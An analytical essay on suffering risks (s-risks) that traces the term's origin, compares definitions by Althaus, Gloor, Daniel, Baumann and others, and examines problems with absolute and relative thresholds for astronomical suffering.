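# Suffering risks: how they are defined and classified

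## What a suffering risk is, and the terms needed to discuss it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, which most writers take to mean far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea belongs to the study of humanity's long-term future, a field that developed out of concern about human extinction. People who work on s-risks worry about another kind of bad future, in which minds continue to exist, possibly in enormous numbers, and a great many of them are miserable.

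Suppose that engineers learn to upload human minds into computers, and that a company wants the uploads to serve as virtual butlers in their owners' homes. One upload, Greta, refuses. Her operator, Matt, speeds up the rate at which time passes for her, so that while he waits a few seconds she endures many months of solitary confinement. The example comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, who took the story from the British television series *Black Mirror*. (The Center, a research group whose main concern is reducing s-risks, went by the name Foundational Research Institute at the time.)

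Greta's ordeal is severe, but it is not an s-risk because it happens to only one person. Daniel then imagines the same confinement imposed on many orders of magnitude more sentient uploads. That would be an s-risk, even though each upload would go through the same thing as Greta.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived as Greta did, there would be 10^16 prisoners around one star, more than a million times the number of human beings now alive. Daniel says it is virtually certain that nothing will happen exactly as in the story, which he uses to represent a broad class of futures. He also points out that Matt bears Greta no ill will and only wants her to comply.

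### Existential risk and the grid of scope and severity

The term "s-risk" is modelled on "x-risk", short for existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as the risk of an event that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction falls under the first half of this definition. The second half covers futures that people or their successors survive to see, such as one in which civilisation collapses and never recovers, or a repressive regime takes hold permanently. Extinction risk is therefore one kind of existential risk, but many people use the two terms as synonyms, which is part of the case for a separate term "s-risk".

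Bostrom defines "risk" relative to what people currently know. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people running it could not be sure. S-risks are risks in the same sense. Calling something an s-risk means that present evidence does not rule it out, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

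Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* classifies risks on a grid of scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from personal (one person) through local and global to pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity is how badly the outcome would affect that population. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin anyone's quality of life. A crushing harm kills, or reduces quality of life permanently and drastically. A fatal car crash, for example, is personal in scope and crushing in severity. Existential risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing, such as human extinction.

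Bostrom also tentatively extended each axis by one step, adding "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity in brackets. A footnote explains both and says that the paper will not explore them. Daniel bases his account of s-risks on these two additions. The table gives Bostrom's examples in the endurable and crushing columns and Daniel's in the hellish one. It omits Bostrom's mildest grade of severity (his example is the loss of one hair) and the row for harms that last many generations but not all of them.

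| Scope | Endurable | Crushing | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash | torture for the rest of one's life, with no escape |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide | |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | a short-lived global tyranny | |
| Pan-generational | | human extinction | |
| Cosmic | | | Greta's confinement, multiplied across a vast population |

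Bostrom's only support for a grade of severity beyond death is that some theories of value allow for states much worse than nonexistence, and he gives horrible incurable diseases as an example. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated certain conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube to live, as worse than death. As Sotala and Gloor acknowledge, these patients were mostly judging conditions they had not lived through, but some people who do live with such conditions choose euthanasia where the law permits it. This is decent evidence that people regard some lives as worse than death, though extending it from a person to a whole civilisation is an analogy. Sotala and Gloor also infer from the empty hellish column that Bostrom still ranked extinction as the worst outcome. That inference seems too strong, because he had explicitly set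 the subject aside.

Bostrom and Daniel use the word "cosmic" differently. In Bostrom's footnote, a risk has cosmic scope if it would destroy the potential of our whole future light cone (roughly, everything that a signal sent from Earth could ever reach) to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Such a disaster might involve no suffering, since it would leave nobody to suffer. Daniel means that the outcome threatens all sentient life in the universe, and in practice he is thinking of the number of victims. The grid was built to measure how much of humanity's future a disaster takes away, so it fits s-risks only loosely. For example, it is not obvious which row should contain a future with trillions of prisoners like Greta and a far larger number of contented people.

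The grid also leaves out probability, which Bostrom treats as a third dimension of how serious a risk is. Daniel calls s-risks "the worst existential risks", but says this is true by definition, because he defines them to have the largest scope and the greatest severity. He rejects the argument that people should therefore work on s-risks before anything else, since a risk with the worst possible outcome might have a negligible chance of happening, or nobody might be able to do anything about it.

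### Where the term came from

Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that if humans or their descendants colonise space, total suffering is more likely to rise than to fall. He described several ways this might happen. Settlers could spread wild animals to other planets, along with the hunger and early death that most wild animals face. Scientists with vast computing power could run simulations detailed enough to contain creatures that feel pain. Useful pieces of software inside an advanced AI might resemble the pain systems of animal brains closely enough to suffer, and Tomasik calls these "suffering subroutines".

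Sources give different dates for the essay because he kept revising it. According to its heading, he first wrote it in December 2011, made major updates in December 2012 and in March and October 2013, and last changed it in July 2019. Some later authors cite it as a work of 2013, and one bibliography lists it as Tomasik (2015), dated April of that year. December 2011 is the earliest date with any support, though parts of the current text may be newer.

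David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the case for a separate term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term". "Essentially" is accurate because his title has the long phrase, while the short form, "s-risks", is in their article. They called Bostrom's definition of existential risk unfortunate because it groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that lead to extinction. In their view, many value systems would regard the two as very different and would not regard extinction as the worst that could happen. They also objected to how people used the term "existential risk". As one example, they quoted the mission statement of a Cambridge research centre that has the term in its name but described its subject as "human extinction-level risks".

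The second complaint is the stronger of the two. Bostrom's definition is broad on purpose, and his 2013 paper criticises the field for attending almost exclusively to extinction. But a broad definition does little to draw attention to other existential risks if readers take "existential" to mean extinction. The reference entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, on the forum LessWrong, treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk, which Althaus and Gloor do not accept for every case. The entry still describes the separate name as a useful reminder that some existential risks are frightening because of the bad experiences they would cause, not just the good ones they would prevent. By 2018 the distinction had gained some acceptance. Sittler (2018), introducing a mathematical model of the argument for prioritising the far future, listed reducing extinction risk, minimising existential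 risk and reducing risks of severe suffering as separate proposals.

### Suffering, sentience, moral patients and expected value

Writers on s-risks use "suffering" to mean experience that feels bad to whoever has it, and they mostly have severe suffering in mind. Daniel measures severity against the life of a chicken in a battery cage, which he considers so bad that it would be better not to bring the bird into existence.

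Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers have not settled whether a computer program could be sentient. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, though he grants that not everyone agrees. If an upload behaves exactly as a desperate prisoner would but feels nothing, then a trillion of them in solitary confinement do not suffer, and his example is not a suffering risk.

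A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Moral patienthood is distinct from sentience, though many people think the two always go together. Someone can accept that a hen feels pain but deny that her pain matters morally. That person considers the hen sentient but not a moral patient, and so would not see a galaxy full of hens in battery cages as a moral catastrophe.

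Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. By contrast, Sotala and Gloor write, a classical utilitarian may consider 10^20 happy lives as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, and so may accept enormous suffering in exchange for even more happiness. People with suffering-focused views reject that trade for various reasons. Some believe that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture, and others that helping those who already exist matters more than creating new happy people. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has produced much of the literature on s-risks, openly holds suffering-focused views, but the concept of an s-risk does not presuppose them. Anyone who thinks that suffering is bad, other things being equal, has some reason to want to avoid an astronomical amount of it, though people disagree about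 what to give up to do so.

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Bostrom uses the idea to show how much depends on humanity's survival. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) then has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. Such calculations explain why people who study the far future care about tiny changes in probability, and they apply to future suffering as well as happiness.

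Tomasik applies the method to suffering. For illustration, he assumes that space colonisation causes 0.5 units of suffering if humane human values stay in control of it, and 1 unit if anything else does, such as a rogue AI or an alien civilisation. He also assumes that humane human values have an even chance of keeping control of colonisation from Earth. The expected suffering from such colonisation is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 units. If nobody from Earth colonises the region, aliens may do so with probability P, and the expected suffering is P × 1. Colonisation from Earth therefore means less expected suffering only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik says that other figures could reverse the result.

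### What depends on the definition

The definition of s-risk determines which scenarios researchers study together. Greta's multiplied confinement, wild animals on newly settled planets and suffering subroutines have little else in common, and preventing them might require computer scientists in one case and ecologists in another. Researchers group them only because of how much suffering each could contain. An engineered plague that kills everyone painlessly is not an s-risk, although it falls under Bostrom's heading along with all the other outcomes that would ruin humanity's future.

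The definition also affects whether work against extinction counts as work against s-risks. Daniel thinks that some of it does not. Building disaster shelters, or making a deadly pandemic less likely, may lower the probability of extinction, but to a first approximation it does not change how the future goes if humanity survives. We can take his point further with some algebra. Let e be the probability of extinction, p the expected suffering if humanity survives, and q the expected suffering if it dies out. Total expected suffering is (1 − e)p + eq. If a shelter lowers e without changing p or q, the total falls only when q is greater than p. If the universe stays empty after humanity is gone, q is zero and the shelter increases expected suffering, because it makes it more likely that anyone will exist to suffer.

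But q may well not be zero. The essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that if humanity died out, another species that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled human-made AI might colonise space instead, possibly with worse results. A pandemic would leave no immediate successor, whereas an AI that had displaced humanity could go on to build minds that suffer, making the same event both an extinction and an s-risk.

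We also can't safely assume that p stays fixed. Althaus and Gloor suspect that shelters would make it worse, because they assume that a society rebuilding after a catastrophe would have worse values and fiercer arms races than the present one. They expect measures that make the world more stable to improve both the chance of survival and the quality of what follows, and they think some work on AI safety could do the same. Daniel agrees about AI safety in general but warns that any specific piece of it may reduce one risk much more than the other. His toy example is a superintelligent AI that shuts itself down after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI would have ample time to kill everyone first, but it would end any suffering that depended on the AI to continue.

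## The definitions in use

Althaus and Gloor have defined s-risks in two ways in the same article. Their earlier definition, preserved in other writers' quotations, was events that would bring about "suffering on an astronomical scale", which they explained as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The text now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, and the definition covers only "action-relevant" suffering, which is roughly the suffering that people and their successors could affect.

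Applying the earlier definition requires examining the history of life on Earth, whereas the current one requires an estimate of the amount of future suffering.

### How the wording changed

The article first appeared on 14 September 2016, according to the Wikipedia entry *Risk of astronomical suffering*. The article's own heading dates the last edit to August 2019, so the current definition was in place by then, though it may have been added in an earlier edit. An online bibliography lists the Center on Long-Term Risk's article under 2019 but has an older summary, with "astronomical quantities of suffering" instead of "cosmically significant amounts". The transcript of Daniel's talk also has a passage marked as updated in June 2019, and the new definition is now at the top of that page, a few paragraphs above the older one he gave his audience. This evidence is consistent with a change in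 the summer of 2019 but doesn't prove it.

In later writing, Gloor requires the suffering to be both astronomical in scope (his example is more than has existed on Earth so far) and significant compared with other sources of expected future suffering. He wants the second condition so that s-risks, provided people can do something about them, are always a top priority for anyone mainly concerned with suffering in the long-term future. This makes part of the case for working on s-risks true by definition. If someone showed that a supposed s-risk accounted for a trivial share of future suffering, Gloor could conclude that it was never an s-risk, rather than that s-risks matter less than he thought.

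The unannounced revision has also made citations ambiguous. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (September 2023) quotes the "cosmically significant" wording and credits it to "Althaus and Gloor 2016". A reader who sees only that citation cannot tell which definition the writer means.

### Other definitions, and the wording that spread

Daniel's 2017 definition keeps the comparison with Earth's past and adds the word "severe", so the outcome must involve "severe suffering on a cosmic scale". Sotala and Gloor use the phrase "severe suffering on an astronomical scale" in the abstract of their December 2017 *Informatica* paper, without the comparison.

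*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) is more specific about size. According to a footnote, the suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so today's factory farming does not qualify. Baumann updated the typology in 2022, so the footnote may date from either year. In a 2022 book, he returned to the more familiar comparison with all suffering on Earth so far. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) adopts the book's definition and treats the definitions by Daniel and by Sotala and Gloor as similar.

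General sources have mostly kept the older comparison. A March 2025 copy of the LessWrong entry refers to "intense suffering in the far future on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, refers to "astronomical amounts of suffering that could vastly exceed all suffering in human history". It cites Althaus and Gloor, whose article no longer contains that comparison. Wikipedia's article still had "astronomical" in its title as of March 2026. This is a small sample, but mainly the Center and its authors seem to use the "cosmically significant" wording, so newcomers are likely to meet the version they dropped.

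| Definition | What an s-risk is | Severity | Scale | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, earlier wording | an event | not stated | astronomical | all suffering on Earth so far |
| Daniel, 2017 | a risk with an adverse outcome | severe | cosmic | all suffering on Earth so far |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 (abstract) | a risk with an adverse outcome | severe | astronomical | none |
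| Baumann, typology, 2018 or 2022 | a scenario | not stated | astronomical | current suffering, by several orders of magnitude |
| Althaus and Gloor, current wording, by August 2019 | a risk of an event | not stated | cosmically significant | expected action-relevant suffering |
| Baumann, book, 2022 | a scenario | severe | astronomical | all suffering on Earth so far |
| Gloor, later version | a risk of an event | not stated | astronomical and also significant | expected future suffering |
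| LessWrong, 2025 copy | a risk that suffering is created | intense | astronomical | all suffering on Earth so far |
| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | a class of existential risk | not stated | astronomical | all suffering in human history |

### The definitions element by element

The distinction in the second column affects how people can talk about s-risks. If an s-risk is an event, it can happen, but if it is the risk of an event, then strictly only the event can happen. Baumann still writes of a "realised" s-risk, and his meaning is clear. He also notes that the word "risk" fits poorly when the suffering is already under way. If wild animals are suffering on a great many planets now, for example, that is a fact. He keeps the word for simplicity, and takes the "risk" to be that we will fail to do what we could to reduce the suffering.

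Writers who call s-risks "events" do not mean that they must be sudden. DiGiovanni calls the rise of factory farming a "discrete event", though by his figures the number of land animals killed for meat each year took half a century to climb from about 10 billion to about 70 billion. He relies on a weaker condition than suddenness, arguing that a focus on s-risks makes sense only if a fairly small set of factors that people today can influence causes a large part of expected future suffering. If that suffering came from countless unrelated sources, there would be no particular event to prevent, just as someone who wanted to improve mental health would have no single target if every illness had its own cause. Knutsson is also willing to call something a disaster even if it is chronic and spread over a wide area.

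About half the definitions mention severity. Under the others, a large enough number of mild headaches would be an s-risk, though the writers who use them seem to have miserable lives in mind. None of the definitions states how bad an experience must be to count as severe. A few writers also look beyond suffering. Knutsson quotes Gloor's 2018 definition of "downside risks" as events that would bring about disvalue on a vastly unprecedented scale, including disvalue other than suffering. A future of universal oppression in which everyone felt content might be a downside risk in this sense, but it would not be an s-risk under any definition in the table.

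"Astronomical" describes a quantity, whereas "cosmic" could also describe a place. Daniel is thinking of the whole universe, but the other definitions leave the location open, so an enormous population of suffering minds in computers around one star could qualify. Suffering on Earth is only the standard of comparison. Grey and Segerie write "human history" instead of "Earth", probably casually, but read literally this greatly lowers the threshold because it leaves out animal suffering. As Baumann points out, wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth.

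Only the LessWrong entry's definition places the suffering in the far future. The other definitions refer to time through the amount of suffering they use as a comparison. "All suffering so far" is a total accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. "Current suffering" is the amount going on at present. "Expected future suffering" is a forecast, so it changes whenever people's expectations about the future change.

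### What "action-relevant" means

DiGiovanni uses "action-relevant suffering" to mean suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control over. On the natural reading, this includes suffering that our distant descendants or their machines could affect, as well as suffering that people can affect now. It would include suffering on a planet that settlers from Earth might reach in a million years.

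Althaus and Gloor restrict the comparison in this way because suffering beyond our influence might far exceed the rest. Suppose we expect one unit of suffering in the part of the universe that Earth's successors can reach, and a billion units beyond it. An event that added five units within reach would multiply the reachable total by six but increase the overall total by only five parts in a billion. If the comparison were with all the suffering in the universe, nothing humanity did could be significant.

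As written, however, the restriction applies to the suffering used for comparison, not to the suffering being assessed. The billion units beyond our reach are enormous compared with one unit of action-relevant suffering, so a catastrophe there would count as an s-risk even though no one from Earth could do anything about it. Althaus and Gloor presumably did not want that result, but Baumann accepts it. He calls such cases non-influenceable s-risks and considers them lamentable but not worth our effort.

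The boundary of what counts as action-relevant is also less clear than it looks. Baumann notes that the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel from Earth. He adds that, on some theories of rational choice, our decisions may still matter beyond that limit if agents there reason as we do. If I choose to be compassionate, that is evidence that a distant agent who thinks like me will choose the same. Some of that agent's victims might then count as action-relevant, but only for a person who accepts this kind of reasoning.

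The word "expected" is also ambiguous. Suppose the future will almost certainly contain one unit of action-relevant suffering, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of an event that would produce 1,000 units. Expected suffering is then about 1.001 units. The event would be roughly a thousand times as large as that, which is surely significant, but it contributes only 0.001 units to the expected total, or about a tenth of one percent. Althaus and Gloor's sentence is most naturally read as comparing the event's size with expected suffering. Gloor's later account instead compares the event's contribution, since he takes the definition to be about "expected scope", meaning probability multiplied by magnitude. His purpose also requires this second comparison, because a remote possibility that adds a tenth of a percent to expected suffering would not be anyone's top priority.

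### Whether the suffering has to be involuntary

When DiGiovanni introduces s-risks in his own words, he describes large numbers of future beings undergoing "intense involuntary suffering". None of the definitions in the table contains the word "involuntary", and he explains in a footnote that suffering need not be involuntary to fall under the concept. He says he focuses on involuntary suffering because the arguments for prioritizing s-risks work equally well whether or not voluntary suffering is included, and because it is less controversial to claim that all involuntary suffering is bad than that all suffering is bad.

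There is some reason to include the condition in the definition. People choose to run marathons, to fast, and to go on grieving when they could distract themselves. If trillions of future people put themselves through severe pain for achievements they valued, and never regretted it, most of us would hesitate to call their civilisation a moral catastrophe. Yet it would be an s-risk on Daniel's wording if there were enough of them. Consent also matters a good deal in the ethics of risk. Knutsson imagines a hermit with no family or friends who swims for pleasure although he might drown, and finds this much less troubling than exposing other people to a danger they have not agreed to.

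But Knutsson's example concerns who may impose a risk on whom, and it doesn't show that suffering stops being suffering when someone agrees to it. A requirement that suffering be involuntary would also be hard to apply to the beings that writers on s-risks worry about most. A hen neither consents to her cage nor refuses it. Daniel describes a possible first generation of sentient AI systems that are "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, so that their makers might hurt them without noticing. We could call suffering involuntary whenever there is no valid consent, which would cover both cases, but then we would need an account of valid consent for artificial minds. A company might design workers that agreed to any treatment, or use months of solitary confinement to try to make them willing, as Matt does with Greta. If involuntariness were part of the definition, manufacturing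 consent in these ways would remove an s-risk without reducing the suffering.

DiGiovanni's compromise therefore seems right. At present it makes little difference to which scenarios count as suffering risks, because hardly any of the scenarios in the literature involve victims who volunteered.

### Gross and net suffering

Gross suffering is the total amount of suffering in an outcome, and net suffering is what remains after subtracting the happiness. The definitions in the table mention only suffering, and the writers who discuss the point confirm that they mean the gross amount. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. They call this an s-risk, although there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one.

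The best argument for counting this way is that a net total depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call the normative exchange rate. If a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, and it takes k units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, the net value is H − kS, which is negative only if k is greater than H/S. In their example, H/S is 10^10, assuming each life contains the same amount of happiness or suffering. Someone who sets k at 1 will find that future overwhelmingly good, but someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may still find it bad.

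People differ over k. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two people who consider an action that leads to one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. One finds it acceptable and the other does not. Under a net definition, these two could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the future contains an s-risk. Under a gross definition, they can agree about whether it does and argue separately about what to give up to prevent the s-risk.

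The choice between a net and a gross measure of suffering also affects the case for taking s-risks seriously. Althaus and Gloor concede that, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps quite a bit more. They also grant that the processes that might create suffering subroutines could create happy ones by accident. The happy subroutines would offset some of the suffering in a net calculation but not in a gross one.

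One objection is that "risk" and "disaster" are evaluative words. Knutsson says a risk involves something unwanted, so whether an outcome with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones should count is a question of value. He thinks it should, and reports that s-risks generally include such mixed outcomes if they contain vast severe suffering. We call scarring a risk of surgery even when the operation is well worth having, so the misery in a magnificent future can still count as a risk, though an optimist may reply that such a future is hardly a disaster. Similarly, in Daniel's example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, the suffering would be worth preventing even if the happiness outweighed it.

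A harder problem is that nobody has said whether to subtract the good parts of a life from the bad parts when measuring suffering. Althaus and Gloor count "unhappy beings", and DiGiovanni writes of lives "dominated by severe suffering". Both descriptions weigh the good parts of a life against the bad and count only lives that are bad overall. The definitions refer only to suffering, which could include every episode of it. If 10^25 people each had a long and excellent life apart from one day of agony, counting every episode would give 10^25 days of severe suffering, far more than Earth has ever seen, while counting only lives that are bad overall would give zero.

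## How much suffering is enough

The definitions compare a possible catastrophe either with past suffering on Earth or with the suffering we should expect in the future. Let B be all suffering on Earth so far, E the expected action-relevant suffering in the future, S the suffering a particular scenario would contain, and p the probability of that scenario.

A scenario passes the absolute test if S is far greater than B, or S > mB, where m is well above one. It passes the relative test if it is large compared with E. Gloor takes "large" to refer to the scenario's expected suffering, p × S, though it could also refer to S alone. On his reading, a scenario passes if pS/E is at least t, the smallest share of expected future suffering that counts as significant. Daniel gives no value for m, and Gloor gives none for t.

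The two tests can give opposite results. This table uses invented figures, with m set at 10 and t at 10 percent.

| Scenario | E | S | p | S/B | pS/E | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large catastrophe, terrible outlook | 1,000,000B | 100B | 100% | 100 | 0.01% | pass | fail |
| Small catastrophe, gentle outlook | 0.001B | 0.01B | 5% | 0.01 | 50% | fail | pass |
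| Enormous catastrophe, terrible outlook | 1,000,000B | 1,000,000,000B | 0.05% | 1,000,000,000 | 50% | pass | pass |

In the first row, the future is certain to contain a catastrophe a hundred times as bad as everything that has happened on Earth, but this makes up only one ten-thousandth of expected future suffering. In the second row, a catastrophe much smaller than all past suffering on Earth makes up half of expected future suffering. Only the third scenario is an s-risk on Gloor's later account, which requires the suffering to be both astronomical and significant.

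A good reason to use p × S rather than S alone in the relative test is that comparing S alone with E makes a catastrophe count as less significant as it becomes more likely. This happens because E includes the scenario's own contribution, so E = pS + R, where R is the expected suffering from everything else. Suppose R is 1 unit and S is 1,000. If the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance, E is 2 and S is 500 times as large. If the chance rises to one half, E becomes 501 and S is only about twice as large. On Gloor's reading, which uses p × S, the catastrophe's share of E rises from 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

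### Problems with the relative threshold

The relative threshold rises and falls with the total amount of suffering expected in the future. Suppose that total is 1,000 units, of which 200, or 20 percent, would come from spreading wild animals to other planets. Researchers then discover that suffering inside computer simulations is much more likely than they had thought, which adds 99,000 units. The wild animals' share drops to 0.2 percent, although their prospects are as bad as before. If engineers later made the simulations harmless, the share would return to 20 percent, and spreading wild animals would become an s-risk again. A pessimist who expects terrible things from many sources may therefore recognise fewer s-risks than an optimist does.

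Other useful terms are relative in the same way. A disease can become a country's leading cause of death without becoming more dangerous, because doctors have learned to treat a deadlier one. People deciding where to put their effort need to know each risk's share of expected suffering, so a baseline that changes with the forecast helps them. Gloor also accepts that people may reasonably disagree widely about E, and thinks they can debate that separately from the definition.

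This is a good defence of the relative threshold as a guide to priorities, but a weaker one of its use in a catalogue of s-risks, because such a list means little without the forecast behind it. Baumann calls the distribution of expected future suffering an open question subject to great uncertainty, so no one can yet supply that forecast. B also changes over time, but much more slowly. If animals have suffered at a constant rate for 500 million years, another year adds one part in 500 million to the total.

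Whether a scenario counts as an s-risk can also depend on how we divide it. Suppose digital minds are forced to work around two hundred stars, and their suffering makes up 40 percent of E, spread equally so that each star accounts for 0.2 percent. If t is 10 percent, the whole scenario is an s-risk but none of its parts is, and the definition includes no rule for deciding whether to count one event or two hundred. The absolute test has the same weakness, since we can divide a catastrophe of 100B into two hundred parts of 0.5B each.

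Baumann finds it plausible that s-risks are distributed over a broad range of sources rather than concentrated in one, and warns that the examples people have thought of may together account for only a small fraction of them. In an earlier introduction, Baumann (2017) argues that s-risks could come about in any number of unrelated ways, so the chance of some s-risk may not be negligible even if each particular one is highly unlikely. If there were two hundred independent scenarios, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. A probability threshold applied to each scenario separately could exclude all two hundred despite this combined risk.

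The best reply is to divide suffering by cause, which fits DiGiovanni's assumption that a few factors account for a large part of it. If the labour camps around all two hundred stars result from a single decision, such as the choice of goals for the AI system that settles them, we should assess that decision, and its share is 40 percent. If each camp has a separate cause, there are two hundred smaller problems, and the definition is not flawed for giving a small share to each.

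But causes, too, can be described narrowly or broadly. We could blame the camps on one company's decision, on the lack of a law against them, or on a general indifference to digital minds, which would also explain a great deal of suffering elsewhere. A cause as broad as "people make bad choices" might account for nearly all of E. It probably makes sense to stop at the widest cause that a single course of action could change. But then the definition would depend on what people can do about a risk, which Gloor meant to keep out of it.

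Counting by share, unlike the absolute test, also limits how many s-risks there can be. The shares of separate causes can't add up to more than 100 percent, so if the threshold t is 10 percent, there are at most ten separate s-risks, and there may be none.

Gloor's version also falls short of its purpose, which was to ensure that s-risks people can reduce are always a top priority for suffering-focused longtermists (those who mainly want to reduce suffering in the long-term future). Suppose one scenario involves 10^25 units of suffering with a probability of 10^-20, and another involves 10^4 units with a probability of one half. The expected suffering is 100,000 units in the first and 5,000 in the second, so the first gets twenty times the weight under Gloor's test. DiGiovanni points out that, on some views in decision theory, it is irrational to work on an arbitrarily small probability of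 a sufficiently bad outcome instead of a much likelier but less severe one. A suffering-focused longtermist with such a view could accept that the first scenario was an s-risk and still work on the second. Gloor's version therefore achieves its purpose only on the further assumption that people should maximise expected value, however small the probabilities.

Even with that assumption, it seems wrong to settle by definition that s-risks are important. The best answer is that the definition leaves open the hard factual question of which scenarios, if any, are s-risks. Emergencies by definition call for prompt action, but a doctor still has to find out whether a patient's chest pain is one. Similarly, someone who adopts Gloor's definition still has to show that a given scenario makes up a significant share of E. If future suffering will come from thousands of small, unrelated sources, nothing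 meets the definition, and suffering-focused longtermists will have to find other priorities.

I think that answer works, provided that writers keep to one definition throughout an argument.

An argument can go wrong by switching definitions partway through. A writer might show that S vastly exceeds B, which requires little more than a huge population and some misery, and then claim the priority that Gloor reserves for scenarios with a large pS/E. The catastrophe in the first row of the table would meet the first definition but deserve almost none of that priority. Gloor concedes that his definition isn't rigorous enough to withstand a lot of scrutiny and offers it as a useful pointer.

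### Problems with the absolute threshold

The absolute test requires a value for "vastly", though not a forecast of the whole future. Baumann's typology comes closest to giving a number, requiring suffering several orders of magnitude above the current amount. His 2017 introduction is more cautious, saying that the scope of s-risks would be far larger than that of present-day sources of suffering but, in a note, not necessarily many orders of magnitude larger. The two statements are compatible, but a threshold of a hundred times the current amount could fit both, and so could one much closer to a million times.

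Rozas, in *Review of the book* (2023), a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, objects that it is hard to say when a possible future becomes an s-risk. Hurting a finger tomorrow clearly isn't one, and suffering that spreads throughout the galaxy clearly is, but there are many cases in between. This is a mild objection by itself, because most useful words have vague boundaries. How much it matters depends on how many scenarios are near the cut-off. Suppose our estimates of S/B are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10 billion. Moving the cut-off from 10 to 1,000 would then reclassify a fifth of the scenarios, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't make the concept useless.

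Slow accumulation is harder to judge. Assume again that suffering on Earth has gone on at its present rate for 500 million years. Suppose that a somewhat more capable humanity settles a hundred planets, each of which ends up with as much suffering per year as Earth has today. After five million years, the planets together will have produced as much suffering as Earth has in its entire past. After a billion years, they will have produced 200 times that amount, or 200B. On the absolute test, this is an astronomical catastrophe, although no planet ever had more suffering per year than Earth has now.

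Whether this is a fault depends on whether the timing of suffering matters. Baumann's case for working on s-risks relies on what Rozas calls temporal impartiality, the view that when someone lives is as morally irrelevant as where. Anyone who accepts this view should be as willing to add up suffering over a billion years as over a hundred planets. The comparison in Baumann's typology doesn't fit this very well. If "current suffering" means the amount going on at present, a hundred planets like Earth would have only two orders of magnitude more, which falls short of "several" however long they last, while a thousand would arguably qualify after a single day. Comparing total suffering over time seems more consistent with temporal impartiality.

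Large civilisations can easily meet the absolute threshold. If a civilisation had ten billion times Earth's present population and one inhabitant in ten thousand were miserable, the miserable would outnumber Earth's present population by a million to one. Almost any future on that scale would contain an s-risk unless it had practically abolished misery. The absolute threshold therefore separates s-risks from today's problems quite well, but it is little help in judging which large futures are worse than others.

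Rozas makes a related point by imagining a future in which sentient beings spread throughout the universe and have amazing lives, except that each has a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes. If there are enough of them, total suffering is astronomical, and he says that Baumann's definition makes this wonderful future a very serious s-risk. In such a sum, 10^19 pinpricks outweigh the torture of eight billion people, even if the torture of one person counts for as much as a billion pinpricks.

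The objection succeeds against Baumann's definition as Rozas reports it, which mentions only total suffering, and against other definitions that leave out severity. It fails against Daniel's, which requires the suffering to be severe. In the talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming, which excludes pinpricks. But requiring severity adds a second cut-off. An experience just below it doesn't count, however many beings have it, while one that is barely worse counts in full. A definition could instead give milder suffering progressively less weight, but if that weight were above zero, a large enough population would still reach the threshold for total suffering.

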